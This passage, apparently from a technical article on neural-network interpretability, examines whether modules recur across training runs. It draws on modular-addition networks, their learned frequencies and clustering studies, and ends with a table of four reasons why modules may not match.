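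Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded the input pair that activated each unit most. They compared the distributions of these pairs using a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance was 0.03 between constant and ordinary attention, and 0.17 to 0.20 between either of these and a design that keeps the two inputs separate. That design produced a torus, the surface of a ring, instead of a disc. Adding the coordinates for a to those for b flattens the torus into a disc, so the researchers count all four designs as versions of one solution.

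Their own data leave some room for doubt. When they applied the older measurements to their networks, the distance between the two kinds of attention was 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, which they describe in their table as a very strong difference, but neither measurement separated every pair of networks. The first layers are evidently very similar, while the complete networks still tend to respond differently to small changes in their inputs. Whether the networks use one procedure or two depends on how much detail the description includes.

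*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a description that covers all these designs. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and several frequencies together leave only one number. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. The paper proves that if the frequencies are chosen at random, a number of them proportional to log p is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones.

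### One procedure, different frequencies

For a test of modules, the frequencies a network learns matter more than whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. Units that share a frequency form a natural module, and runs with the same settings learn different frequencies. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) lists the frequencies for four runs on addition modulo 113.

| Run | Frequencies |
|---|---|
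| 1 | 16, 30, 56 |
| 2 | 43, 49, 52, 53 |
| 3 | 19, 25, 33, 56 |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 |

Only frequency 56 appears twice across the four runs. Four random selections of the same sizes from the 56 possible frequencies would share 1.3 on average, so the overlap is about what chance predicts. Three runs on a related task, the symmetries of a regular 59-sided polygon, shared nothing in their corresponding lists.

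Activation matching can't help here because, over all pairs of inputs, ideal units with frequencies 16 and 43 have a correlation of exactly 0 before the ReLU. They still perform the same computation, but on differently labelled numbers. If the researcher multiplies both inputs by 38 (modulo 113), run 1's frequency-16 units respond as frequency-43 units do, because 16 × 38 leaves a remainder of 43 when divided by 113. The same relabelling turns run 1's other frequencies into 10 and 19, which run 2 doesn't have, so the researcher can align the modules one at a time but not all together.

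Since 113 is prime, multiplying every number by 38 modulo 113 leaves the task unchanged, and nothing in the task favours one frequency over another, so the random seed must determine which frequencies a network uses. When the modulus is composite, the task does favour some frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that networks trained on addition modulo 66 favoured frequencies that share a factor with 66.

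The network's design can also determine whether modules recur, so studies of the same task can reach opposite conclusions. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding (a learned list of numbers for each input) learn units for every possible frequency, so every run has the same set of modules. With a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer, networks learn only a handful of frequencies, which differ between runs.

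McCracken and colleagues recount how two teams reached different explanations of networks that learn to combine permutations. One team explained the networks as multiplying matrices that represent the permutations. The other trained networks under identical conditions and found circuits based on cosets, which are equal-sized blocks into which a group divides. The networks may still have worked the same way, so a researcher should apply the same method of explanation to both runs before concluding that they use different procedures.

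### Clusters of images that differ between runs

Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, used the adjusted Rand index to compare clusters from separate runs. A test of modules would do the same with clusters of units, but they clustered images. Their results show whether two runs group the same inputs together, and are relevant to modules only by analogy.

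In one study, researchers trained image classifiers on 13 broad categories, such as birds and furniture. Each category contained four narrower classes that were never given to the network as labels. The researchers then clustered the images within each category by the activations those images produced. At every layer, the clusters from three runs matched the hidden classes almost equally well, but in most layers the clusters from different runs agreed little with each other.

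Matching errors can't explain this, because an image keeps its identity from one run to the next. Random starting points can't either, because the clustering algorithm doesn't use them and gives the same clusters each time it is repeated on one network. Noise in the clusters could explain it, because two runs can agree equally well with a reference and still agree very little with each other. Suppose a category has two equally large classes, and each run assigns 70% of the images to the right class, with independent errors. Each run then has an index of about 0.16 with the true classes, but the two runs have an index of only 0.03 with each other.

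The runs agreed much better when the categories were artificial. After Nguyen and Kornblith shuffled the classes so that each category combined unrelated things, the late layers of different runs produced similar clusters. These layers also recovered the hidden classes best. An obvious division in the data seems to make a grouping more likely to recur than a subtle one does.

They also compared every layer of one run with every layer of another. In VGG-16, corresponding layers generally agreed best, though still weakly. In ResNet-50, a layer sometimes agreed better with a different layer from the same stage of the network. This is weak evidence that trained networks, like hand-built ones, can do similar work at slightly different depths.

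### Four reasons why a module may not recur

These cases suggest four explanations for low agreement between the modules of two runs, apart from unstable clustering. The neuron matching may have failed. The same function may be in a different part of each network. The two runs may use the same subspace with a different basis, meaning that their units are different mixtures of the same signals. Or the runs may use different procedures to do the task. The table shows what a researcher should find on fresh inputs under each explanation.

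| Reason | Closest single unit in the other run | Linear prediction from the other run's units |
|---|---|---|
| Failed match | Close, in the same layer, but paired with another unit | Good from the same layer |
| Same function in another place | Close, but in another layer | Better from the other layer |
| Same subspace, another basis | Not close in any layer | Good, in both directions |
| Different procedure | Not close in any layer | Poor from every layer before the last few |

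Two networks with identical modules can appear to differ if their units are matched incorrectly. One sign of this is a unit that correlates much more strongly with another unit in the corresponding layer than with its assigned partner. A better matching may then exist, and using it should increase the agreement between the modules. This comparison needs care when units are near-duplicates, because several may have the same best partner.

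Another run may compute the same signal in a different layer, so the search has to cover all layers, and so does its null comparison. A high correlation shows where a signal is present, but not where the network computed it. In the hand-built pair, the second layer of each network contains the results of both tests, and the different order is visible only in the first layers. The earliest layer where a signal appears is therefore more informative than the layer with the highest correlation.

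Two runs can represent the same information in different bases, so that a weighted sum of many units in one run reproduces each unit in the other, although no single unit does. The unstable features of sparse autoencoders followed this pattern, differing between seeds but covering nearly the same subspace. Each run should predict the other, because prediction in one direction can discard information. For example, a disc can be computed perfectly by flattening a torus, but the torus can't be recovered from the disc. A wide layer can also predict many things by chance, so the researcher should limit the prediction to as many directions as the module uses and compare it with predictions from shuffled inputs and from an untrained network.

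**A different procedure.** Poor linear prediction between two runs doesn't show that they use different procedures, because one may encode the same information in a nonlinear form. Frequencies 16 and 43, for example, fail every linear test but belong to the same general procedure. Positive evidence comes from testing a prediction on which the two procedures differ, such as whether the correct answer's score depends on a − b. If the pattern of scores differs consistently, and by more than it varies among runs of the same kind, the difference can't come from reordered units or a rotated subspace, since neither affects the outputs. But matching outputs don't establish a shared procedure, since networks A and B produce identical outputs while running their tests in opposite orders.

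More than one of the four reasons can apply to the same pair of runs, so a researcher should make these checks separately for each module. They should check for a failed match first, because it is the only one of the four that better matching of units within the same layer can fix.
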